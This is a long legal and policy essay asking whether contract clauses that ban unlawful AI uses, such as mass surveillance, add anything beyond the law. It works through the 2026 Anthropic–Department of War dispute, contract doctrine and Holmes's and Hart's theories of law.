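# Do contractual limits on AI use add anything when the conduct is already unlawful?

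## The question and the dispute that raised it

Companies that supply AI systems usually include use limits in their contracts, which are terms that say what customers may not do with the systems. Many use limits cover conduct that the law does not prohibit, but some forbid what the law already forbids, as when a supplier makes a government agency promise not to carry out mass surveillance of the country's own citizens. A use limit that repeats the law is a duplicating clause. Such a clause might add nothing, because the agency must obey the law with or without the promise. Or it might give the supplier a way to enforce the rule, a say in what the rule means, or a right to sue that the statute does not provide.

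The question came to public notice in early 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two limits on their use by the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025). The limits barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The Department wanted an any-lawful-use clause instead, which would let it use the models for any purpose the law allows.

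Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, turned the episode into a puzzle in March 2026. He set it out in four steps on his blog, in *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*, on Dorf on Law:

1. Anthropic wanted exceptions to a contract that would let the Department use its products for "any lawful purpose".
2. Mass surveillance is not lawful, and autonomous weapons at present would do so little to spare civilians that their use probably violates international law.
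3. The general wording therefore arguably excludes both uses already.
4. Why, then, did Anthropic think it needed the exceptions?

Dorf's short answer was that Anthropic was right not to trust the Department to interpret the law correctly and obey it. But the puzzle arises only if the conduct is already unlawful, and Dorf hedged on that point. In a longer column, *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies*, he argued that mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, but he also discussed circumstances in which it could be legal. Where it is legal, an any-lawful-use clause permits it, so an exception for it adds a limit that the law does not impose.

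Anthropic gave the Department other reasons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". It also feared that Claude would collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The court explained in its earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that an agency could break civil-liberties law by accident this way. This concern does not depend on distrusting officials. Even an official who fully intends to obey the law gains something from a clause that keeps an unreliable tool away from the task, but nothing from promising again to obey.

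### How a use limit reaches the customer

The simplest way for a supplier to limit an agency's use of AI is to write the limit into their contract. More often the contract refers to the supplier's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses for all customers. Anthropic's terms for federal buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft, work this way. One clause requires each party to comply with the laws that apply to it, and the next allows the customer to use the service only in compliance with the usage policy. Where the policy forbids something illegal, the buyer has therefore promised twice not to do it. Under an archived version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company could slow, suspend or end a violator's access.

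Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* allows the company to tailor its limits to a government customer's mission and legal authorities if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The company's help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use that Anthropic may permit for selected agencies, and lists domestic surveillance among the uses it still prohibits. The version that covered the Department was looser than the commercial one and by January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations, but it always kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

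A limit can also come through a contractor. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a company that builds data-analysis platforms for governments, and since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through such partners. The partners agreed to Anthropic's policy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, referred to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", meaning the firm that deals directly with the government. By that description, the contractor made the promise to Anthropic. The Department's obligations, and to whom it owed them, depended on the terms the contractor passed on.

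None of these routes gives the supplier physical control of the system. A technical control is a means of blocking or detecting a use while the system runs, such as a classifier that screens requests, and Anthropic had almost none for the Department's work. The Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov did record a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) said that once Claude is in a classified environment, the company can neither see its use nor switch it off. Anthropic does shape in advance, through training, what its models will agree to do, and the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), gave weight to occasions when such built-in restrictions had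 stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

### A duty to the public and a duty to a contract partner

A constitutional rule or statute against surveillance binds an agency no matter which company supplies its software. The agency owes that duty to the public, and no supplier can waive it by agreement. Prosecutors, inspectors general, Congress and the courts enforce it, and sometimes the people affected do too.

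To enforce a statute, a private person needs a private right of action, which is a right under the statute to sue over its breach. In a US federal court, they also need standing, which means showing a concrete injury of their own. Disapproval or a general fear of the government's conduct is not enough. The court must also be able to order a remedy, such as damages or an injunction ordering the government to stop. A person can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Someone with a right to sue may be unable to prove that the agency ever watched them, or someone who proves an injury may find that the statute offers no remedy against the government.

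A contractual duty is owed to the other party to the contract, who may insist on it, waive it or bargain it away without anyone else's consent. Outsiders normally cannot enforce the promise, except for third-party beneficiaries, who can because the parties made it for their benefit.

Suppose an agency uses an AI system to search Americans' private messages, violating both the Fourth Amendment and a use limit in its contract with the supplier. The people whose messages it searched may have a constitutional claim, but they didn't sign the contract, so they have no claim under it unless they count as beneficiaries. The supplier has a contract claim, but it generally cannot sue for a violation of other people's constitutional rights. The use limit therefore gives the supplier a claim but changes little for the people whose messages were searched.

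### Plainly unlawful, disputed and lawful conduct

Arguments about duplicating clauses often go wrong by treating "mass surveillance" as one activity with one legal status. It covers at least three situations.

Some conduct is plainly unlawful, meaning that all sides agree the law forbids it. An example is federal agents recording Americans' domestic phone calls in an ordinary criminal investigation, without a warrant, consent or an emergency, and then having an AI system sort the recordings.

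The legality of other conduct is disputed. For example, an agency might buy the location records of millions of Americans from a commercial broker and have an AI system assemble them into an account of each person's life. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can now combine such scattered data automatically and at scale. Dorf's second step, by contrast, treats mass surveillance as illegal, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the Department took the same view. Either these speakers had different activities in mind or they disagreed about the law. Outside experts also disagreed. In Axios' *AI's mass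 surveillance problem* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, blamed the dispute partly on a lack of clear, current rules for advanced AI, while a former Pentagon official thought existing policy was sufficient. In a case like this, much depends on who has interpretive authority, the power to decide, when it matters, what a law or a clause means.

Some surveillance of Americans is lawful. For example, a judge may approve a wiretap on one American suspected of spying for a foreign state, and the agents may want an AI system to transcribe the calls. A contract clause against all domestic surveillance would rule out this lawful use, but a clause against only mass surveillance would not.

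A contract clause duplicates the law only where the conduct is plainly unlawful. Where the law is disputed, a clause can settle the point between the two parties, and where the conduct is lawful, a clause can prohibit it. Whether it does either depends on the drafting. A freestanding prohibition defines the forbidden conduct in its own words, so it applies whatever the law turns out to be. A prohibition by reference forbids only what named laws or policies forbid. It adds no new prohibition on lawful conduct, and where the law is disputed, it leaves the parties with the same dispute over what the contract forbids.

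### The dispute, July 2025 to March 2026

On 14 July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years. When the awards were announced, the Department had already worked under Anthropic's use limits for months, and it had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in force.

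The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. The Department asked Anthropic to drop every use limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. From 4 December 2025, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months.

On 9 January 2026, in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memorandum to senior leaders, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wrote that the Department must use models free of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". Taken literally, that objection does not apply to a clause that prohibits only what the law already prohibits, because such a clause limits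 no lawful application. It does apply to clauses that cover lawful or disputed conduct, and to any clause that lets the supplier argue about which uses are lawful.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Department would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He warned that the Department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the limits.

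Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Department could choose another contractor and offered to help with the handover. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and other agencies that relied on it. He accused the company of trying to make the Department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Just over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Department to make the supply chain designation and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

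OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department the same day and published an account of it on 28 February. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the Department already reflects the bans on domestic mass surveillance and on leaving the use of force to machines "in law and policy, and we put them into our agreement". His description raises Dorf's puzzle again, because the Department was willing to sign a contract that addressed mass surveillance, at least in a form that it understood as repeating existing law. On 2 March the two sides added language on commercially acquired data, the practice that Amodei had used as his example.

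Anthropic's formal designation is dated 3 March. The company received it the next day, in two letters that relied on different statutes. That same morning, Michael had sent Amodei new contract language, saying they were "very close". The Northern District of California held the designation unlawful under one statute in August 2026, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it under the other in September, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

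### Three positions and where they part

There are three positions on such clauses. The redundancy view is that a clause adds nothing when it merely repeats the law, and gives a private company an improper veto over public decisions when it does more. Defenders answer that the clause lets a party outside the agency interpret the law too, with standing under the contract to say that a use has broken it. Sceptics of both positions think that the wording of contracts matters little, and that only statutes or technical controls prevent surveillance. The disagreement is about six points: whether the law already forbids the conduct, and who has decided that; what the published clauses commit the customer to; what a supplier can do about a breach, including one it cannot see; who can go to court; what has happened when someone tried to enforce terms that duplicate the law; and what consequences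 a supplier faces for insisting on such a term.

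## The case that the clause is redundant and gives suppliers an improper veto

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, made both arguments in one post on 26 February 2026, the day before Anthropic's deadline. He wrote that the Department had no interest in using AI for "mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)" (quoted in Fox News, 2026). He said it wanted Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" on which it makes operational decisions, according to the Associated Press report in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says AI Company 'Cannot In Good Conscience Accede' To Pentagon* (2026).

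The post makes two arguments, that a ban on illegal conduct adds nothing and that a private company has no business deciding what the military may do. People who hold the redundancy view usually make both together, but the first is strongest if the clause bans only what the law already bans, and the second is strongest if it bans more.

### A promise to obey the law

The redundancy argument starts, like Dorf's puzzle, from the point that a licence for all lawful purposes already excludes unlawful ones. Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, relied on this point in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* when a reporter asked why the Department would not write the two bans into the contract. He answered that the law and Pentagon policies already barred both uses, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". If the Department used the tool unlawfully, he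 said, "that's on us".

The redundancy argument resembles contract law's pre-existing duty rule. A promise normally binds only if the other side gives something in return, called consideration, and under this rule a person who does what they already had to do has given nothing. In the textbook case, the English decision *Stilk v Myrick* (1809), two sailors deserted during a voyage, and the captain promised to share their wages among the rest of the crew if they worked the ship home. The court refused to enforce his promise because the crew was already bound to do that work. American courts also apply the rule to public duties, so a police officer who arrests a suspect in the line of duty generally cannot claim a reward for it. By the same reasoning, an agency that promises a supplier to respect the Fourth Amendment has given the supplier nothing new.

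However, the rule does not make a duplicating clause void. Courts look for consideration in the bargain as a whole, not in each clause. The agency pays, the supplier provides the service, and that exchange supports every promise in the contract. The rule would matter only if the agency gave nothing except its promise to obey the law, for instance if a supplier cut its price halfway through a contract in return for that promise alone. For an ordinary AI contract, the rule supports a judgement about value, namely that a promise to obey the law adds nothing to the price.

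The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, applies the rule only where the duty is "neither doubtful nor the subject of honest dispute". Someone who gives up conduct they honestly believe is lawful has given up something, even if a court would later have ruled against them. Many courts also accept as consideration a promise to perform a duty owed to somebody else, because the new partner gains a right it did not have before. An agency's duty under surveillance law is hard to classify this way, because the supplier belongs to the public to which the agency owes the duty but usually cannot enforce it in court. The doctrine therefore supports the redundancy view for plainly unlawful conduct but not for disputed conduct.

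### Who decides what the military may do

Michael made the democratic argument to reporters in February, saying that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write regulations, and that no company would "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). He added that the Department did want guardrails, so long as they suited military work. In a 27 February post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and objected to control by "unelected tech executives". In April, after the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the supply chain designation, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Department,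 "not a tech company".

Writers outside the government have defended the same position. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery asked what standard should decide which uses are allowed, if not laws that an elected Congress passes. Amodei, he pointed out, is neither elected nor accountable to the public. His argument does not depend on the clause being redundant. He recalled that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had been "aggressive and creative" in interpreting surveillance law, and he thought one might have hoped that telephone companies would resist it as Anthropic did. His remedy was new laws and stronger oversight. A person can think that the law is inadequate and distrust the Department's reading of it, yet still deny that a company should make up for the law's shortcomings. Thompson rested most of his case on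 the blunter claim that no state will tolerate a private power that rivals its own, which may explain the government's conduct but does little to justify it.

In a post that Thompson quoted, Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, argued that a limit on autonomous weapons with an exception for defence is less simple than it sounds, because someone has to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive. The words "mass" and "surveillance" raise the same difficulty. Whoever holds a right under the clause has a claim to interpret it. This is the best point on the Department's side, because it applies even to a clause that matches the law exactly. A supplier and an agency can read the same statute differently, so a supplier acting in good faith could treat a lawful operation as a breach.

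*Frontier AI, Anthropic, and the Limits of Vendor Power in War*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, reduces the dispute to "who decides what law permits in the first place". It argues that the president decides first, and that courts, Congress and elections correct him if he is wrong. This works when a contested question reaches a court or Congress, but an operation on a classified network may reach neither.

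Defenders of the view disagree about how much freedom a supplier keeps. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, responded to the August ruling against the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may enjoy the benefits of a place inside military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Luckey would allow less, telling Fortune (2026) that anyone who wants a defence company to go "beyond the law", even in choosing whom to work with, wants a "corporatocracy".

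Thayer's more moderate version of the argument has to explain why a company that may refuse to sell at all should not be allowed to sell with a condition. The condition binds the Department only if accountable officials sign it, and they remain free to buy elsewhere. Thayer answers that once the military depends on a system, the supplier's condition applies to operations that nobody foresaw at signing. Amuse on X illustrates this with a manufacturer that disapproves of a war and has sold tanks whose software will not let them start without the manufacturer's approval.

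Dependence on a supplier is a real problem, and the Department gave itself six months to replace Claude. But the tank comparison does not fit, because Anthropic had no switch to shut Claude off. On 17 March, Michael declared to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in future updates of the model. The government later told the court that it feared hidden changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, striking the clause from the contract would not have removed the danger, since a supplier could sabotage an operation without a use limit.

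### Exceptions and the disputed telephone call

Michael also had a practical complaint, which he described to Pirate Wires (2026). He said that when he took over the Department's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of terms on what he could not do, including a ban on planning kinetic strikes (attacks with physical weapons). He began to put scenarios to Anthropic. In one, a swarm of drones attacks a base at night, faster than any human could respond, and an AI system could direct a laser against them. Anthropic agreed to an exception. Then he described hypersonic missiles with 90 seconds to react. By his account, Anthropic replied that this might be an exception too, "but just call me every time something happens and you need an exception".

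He concluded that exceptions could not work because, as he said in remarks reported by SecurityWeek, he could not predict what the Department might use AI for over the next 20 years. The Department then began to insist on "all lawful use". *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report, quotes an unnamed Pentagon official as saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

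Accounts conflict over whether Anthropic ever asked for a telephone call. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei had said in early December that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's side said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. Its spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and said every version of its proposed language allowed missile defence. A defence official's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) involved an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January. Michael told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

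The court record contains less than these stories suggest. In his memorandum of 2 March, on which the supply chain designation rested, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but he gave no basis for this. The Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on that chain beyond the use limits. Michael explained the phrase only on 24 March, after Anthropic had sued. He declared that it referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said that the Department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. The court did not decide whether anyone had said this.

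Even if someone did, a call to ask for an exception to one limit is much narrower than a role in approving operations. But an exception that depends on someone answering the phone is of little use to a commander with 90 seconds, so Michael had good reason to reject such a term. His reason applies to weapons but carries over poorly to the other limit, because an agency that wants to analyse the records of millions of Americans has time to ask a lawyer.

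Michael also cited as evidence of the veto a question that an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The executive asked how the operation had used Claude, and Michael took the question as a hint that Anthropic might pull its software if it disapproved. Anthropic called his account false. The Northern District of California noted that the record did not show what the executive's concern was, that Michael identified no step to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology saw no cause for alarm in the question itself. She said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI use* (2026) that she hoped the company was asking how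 to help the military use an unpredictable technology safely. The Department feared that Anthropic could stop a lawful operation, but the record shows no occasion on which the company tried to do so.

### What the refusal reveals

An agency that intends to obey the law gives up nothing by promising not to do what the law forbids. Michael Dorf pressed this point on Dorf on Law, where he drew "the obvious inference" that Trump and Hegseth refused the clause because they want to use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Department refused to promise, even though refusing put at risk the only frontier model then running on its classified networks. On this reasoning, either the clause forbade something lawful or the Department did not intend to obey the law.

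The reply is that even an official with no wish to spy on anyone could have reasons to refuse the clause. By signing, the Department would have accepted a private company as a judge of its compliance. Hegseth had also ordered any-lawful-use language into every AI contract, and a concession to Anthropic would have given Google, OpenAI and xAI reason to ask for the same. Finally, courts try to give each term in a contract some effect, so a judge who found a ban on mass surveillance next to a licence for all lawful purposes might decide that the parties meant the ban to cover something lawful.

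The Department's offers fit this reply quite well. Michael told CBS News that the Department would put in writing that it was "specifically acknowledging" the federal laws that restrict surveillance of Americans, but he would not write the ban itself. An agency that objects to an outside judge would do the same, because a contract that only refers to existing law, unlike one with a freestanding ban, leaves the agency's own reading of that law in place. Anthropic complained that the proposed language came with "legalese" that would allow the Department to disregard the safeguards at will.

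But an agency would make the same offer if it wanted to continue a practice that it considered lawful and the supplier called mass surveillance. Michael's own remarks suggest that this was part of the dispute. When he spoke to Pirate Wires about Amodei's worry over purchased data, he protested that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet themselves, "but I can't do that?" The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* reports that he said on a podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people". In these remarks he objects to losing a practice as well as to having a supplier judge it.

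Dorf's inference therefore goes too far if it means that the Department planned surveillance it knew was illegal. Michael denied any interest in that, saying that domestic surveillance was the work of other agencies and "not our business". A refusal alone cannot prove him wrong, but it does support the narrower inference that Anthropic's limit covered some activity the Department regarded as lawful and wanted to keep available.

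### "Illegal" and "beyond what is in the law"

Four days after Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, Michael's memorandum cited as a reason for the designation Anthropic's insistence on terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". It also described the terms as restricting "warfighting operations beyond the limitations imposed by law". These descriptions appear to conflict with Parnell's statement, since a ban on illegal conduct cannot constrain anyone beyond the law.

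The other limit, on lethal autonomous warfare, removes part of the conflict. Parnell used the word "illegal" only for surveillance. He said merely that the Department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Michael also cited Pentagon policies on such weapons, which the Department can change. A contractual ban would therefore bind the Department more tightly than the law does, and the memorandum's reference to warfighting fits that ban. If the memorandum concerned only weapons, both men could be right, and the limit on surveillance could still be redundant.

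Michael's complaints about data make that reading hard to sustain. They suggest that the two sides meant different things by "mass surveillance". In Parnell's post it seems to mean surveillance that the law forbids, which makes his parenthetical remark true almost by definition. Anthropic also used the term for the automated assembly of purchased data, whose legality is disputed, and Amodei's public statement acknowledged that some of what he wanted to prohibit might be "currently legal". If so, both were right, Parnell about the conduct he had in mind and Michael about the clause Anthropic had proposed.

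The statements can both be true, but only in a way that weakens the redundancy argument. If the surveillance limit constrained the Department beyond the law, it was not redundant, and Parnell's parenthesis was no answer to it. If it was redundant, it blocked no lawful operation, and the veto objection depends on the chance that the supplier would misread the law. Luckey's point about definitions shows that this could happen. The Department evidently thought the risk tolerable in some form, because it accepted language on mass surveillance in its agreement with OpenAI.

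## The case that the clause adds a second reader of the law

The Department feared that a supplier might misread the law and treat a lawful operation as a breach. Defenders of the clause point out that the agency can misread the law too, and that there may be nobody outside it in a position to object. An agency that decides which uses are lawful and then carries them out judges its own conduct. A use limit in the contract gives the supplier its own grounds to object, refuse or leave.

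Michael Dorf relies on this point when he answers his own puzzle by saying that Anthropic was right not to trust the Department's reading of the law. He explained on the blog Dorf on Law why this matters more now than in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes. The government could then collect far more than its employees could read, and AI removes that limit. A programme with fewer analysts also has fewer people inside the agency who might notice something wrong and protest, though Dorf did not draw this consequence.

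The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital privacy group, made the argument in more detail in a D.C. Circuit brief filed with an *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They gave three reasons why "all lawful uses" protects people poorly. First, Congress has not closed the gap on purchased data that Amodei described. Second, where Congress has set limits, government lawyers have stretched words such as "relevant" and "targeted" far beyond their ordinary meaning. Third, the executive branch often decides in secret what is lawful, as it did with the warrantless wiretapping that began soon after September 2001, and then resists court review.

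The gap in the law on purchased data is a reason for a clause that goes further than the law. An agency's stretched or secret interpretations of a statute are reasons for a clause even where the statute already forbids the conduct, since a prohibition protects few people if the agency alone decides what it means. Sometimes the agency also writes the rules. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that the Department can change many of the existing rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons whenever it likes.

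Anthropic's own argument for the surveillance limit was narrower, since it rested on gaps in current law and not on who interprets the law. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company denied ever asking for a role in approving the Department's operations, and it cited Amodei's statement that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Anthropic did not present itself as a second judge of legality but, as Palmer Luckey's point about definitions implies, the clause gives it that role whether or not it wants it.

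The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting Anthropic in its California lawsuit, and employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians backed the company in the D.C. Circuit. This support is weak evidence for the second-reader view, because the lawsuits were about whether the government may punish a supplier for insisting on a limit. Someone can believe it may not and still think the limit is pointless.

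### Holmes's bad man and Hart's scorer

Two classic texts on the nature of law explain why it might matter who reads a rule. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge and later a justice of the US Supreme Court, advised anyone who wanted to understand the law, and nothing else, to look at it as a bad man does. The bad man cares nothing for ethics but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money, so he is interested in what judges are likely to do to him, not in what follows from legal principles. Holmes likewise defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, to say that someone has a legal duty is to predict that a court will make them suffer if they breach it.

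Suppose an agency's lawyers apply this test to a secret surveillance programme whose targets will never learn of it. The lawyers can predict that no court will act, so on Holmes's definition the agency has no legal duty on the point, whatever the statute says. A contract that allows "all lawful purposes" then excludes only the uses that the agency's own lawyers decline to approve. A specific limit in the contract can change the prediction, but only if breaking it has a consequence the agency would rather avoid, such as losing the supplier or having to answer questions from Congress.

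Holmes's theory applies equally to contracts. He wrote that the duty to keep a contract is a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it, except in the few cases where a court would order performance. Under that theory, a clause that no court would enforce has no more legal force than a statute that no court would enforce. But Holmes meant the bad man as a device for seeing the law clearly, and many officials obey rules that nobody will ever enforce against them. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that Holmes's liking for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. The argument from Holmes is best read as describing the worst case, an agency that obeys only the rules someone can make it obey.

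The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the idea that law is whatever courts say it is. In chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he asks the reader to imagine a game whose players keep the score themselves. They have competing interests but mostly agree, because each tries to apply the same scoring rule. Then they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. For the purposes of the game, the score is now what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If the only scoring rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, they would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

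A real scorer has some freedom because general words have what Hart calls an open texture, meaning that they fit some cases clearly and others doubtfully. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers roller skates. A scorer who rules against the settled core of a rule's meaning is still wrong, even though the decision is final.

Hart wrote about courts, so his argument needs an extra step before it applies to an agency whose reading of the law no court reviews. Unlike Hart's scorer, the agency is also a player. Its reading is final only because nobody else checks it, not because a rule makes it final, as one does for a supreme court's. Hart thought a game could survive occasional bad calls, but that if they became frequent, or if the scorer repudiated the rule, the players would either stop accepting the calls or find themselves playing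 scorer's discretion. He argued that a rule exists only if people generally comply with it and most treat a breach as wrong and criticise it. They can criticise only the breaches they know about, and a supplier with a clause to uphold might be one of the few outsiders who know enough to do so.

### What a second reader can do

A supplier that wants to act on its own reading of the law has five options, ranging roughly from mildest to most drastic. Each depends on conditions that a contract may not provide.

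1. Ask before use. The supplier asks what a new task is for, what data it involves and which legal authority covers it. For this to work, the agency must announce new kinds of use in advance, and someone at the supplier must have clearance to hear the answer. Anthropic, with no view of how the Department used Claude, could ask only about what the Department or a contractor told it.
2. Put an objection on record. The supplier writes to the agency that, on its reading, a use breaks the clause. It needs the facts, wording definite enough to quote, and a recipient who has to reply. A letter stops nothing by itself. It does make it harder for officials to claim later that nobody raised the point, and an inspector general or a court may read it even if the public cannot.
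3. Refuse a new task. The supplier declines to train or adapt a system for a purpose that it thinks the clause forbids, much as a few telephone and internet companies have resisted surveillance demands. This has force only if the agency needs something new. Anthropic could refuse to build a tool but could not stop the Department from using one it already had.
4. Withdraw. The supplier ends the relationship, which requires a right to stop and a licence that it can revoke. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted terms that would give the government an "irrevocable" licence for any lawful purpose, as Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, pointed out. A supplier that accepted those terms could object to a use but could not withdraw the licence. Withdrawal also has to leave time for a handover,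 which Anthropic offered, so that lawful operations do not fail halfway.
5. Tell Congress or the public. The supplier needs facts that it may lawfully disclose and some protection from retaliation. Amodei could publish his objection in February because it concerned the terms of a contract. Had it concerned a classified operation, he could have described it only to people with clearance.

The effect of refusing or withdrawing also depends on what competitors do. According to Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic*, xAI had accepted an all-lawful-use clause by the time Hegseth met Amodei, and Emil Michael said that OpenAI and Google had agreed to one in principle. If an agency can take the same work to another company within weeks, a refusal only delays the work. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) concluded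 that governance frameworks should not leave principled companies to stand alone.

Anthropic went public while the two sides were still arguing over wording, before anyone had reported a disputed use of Claude for surveillance. The ACLU and its partner considered the company's statements a critical contribution to public debate about AI and government power. If they were right, asking for a clause can inform the public even if the agency never signs it.

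There is less evidence that the limits worked as a check on actual use. Amodei told the Department that he knew of no case in which they had obstructed a military operation. That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic exercised a veto, but it also means that, as far as he knew, the limits had never stopped the Department from doing anything it wanted to do. Anthropic also had no direct way to find out whether the Department had broken them.

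### If a wrong call is still wrong

Defenders of the clause can use Hart's scorer, whose call is final but can still be wrong, to explain how an agency's final reading of the law can be mistaken. If so, a lawyer's approval does not make an unlawful programme lawful. A licence for "all lawful purposes" does not cover every purpose the agency calls lawful, and it excludes a plainly unlawful use even when a legal memorandum supports that use.

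But this also suggests that a supplier with only an any-lawful-use clause is already a second reader of the law. It can say that a use was unlawful, and therefore not covered by the licence, even if the contract has no separate ban on mass surveillance.

A separate ban adds much only if it applies whether or not the conduct is unlawful, because the supplier can then argue from the text of the contract. Otherwise the supplier has to prove that the agency violated the Fourth Amendment or a surveillance statute, which is hard when the programme is secret and no court has settled the law. The agency could also insist on wording under which it alone decides what is lawful, and the supplier could then no longer complain under the contract that the agency had misjudged the law.

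The supplier's role as second reader is harder to defend when the legality of the conduct is disputed. Hart thought that whoever decides a doubtful case makes a choice, guided by the purpose of the rule and by resemblance to the clear cases. If the law on analysing purchased location records is doubtful, a supplier that objects to the analysis can say only that it would have chosen differently, not that the agency has defied a settled rule. It then has to explain why its choice deserves any weight.

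### Whose reading, and in whose interest

Ben Thompson objects that nobody elected a supplier's executives. That objection applies to their reading of the law as much as to contractual limits that go beyond the law. Why should anyone prefer their reading of a surveillance statute?

Defenders of the clause need not claim that the supplier's reading of the law binds anyone else. On Hart's account, a player can see that the scorer has recorded a run when the batsman never moved, and needs no authority to say so. The supplier can likewise judge what the law requires and use that judgment as a reason for its own conduct, such as declining further work. The Department confused a company's refusal to help with a power to forbid when it spoke of a veto. Refusing has nearly the same effect as forbidding only when the agency depends on the system, which is the case Thayer had in mind.

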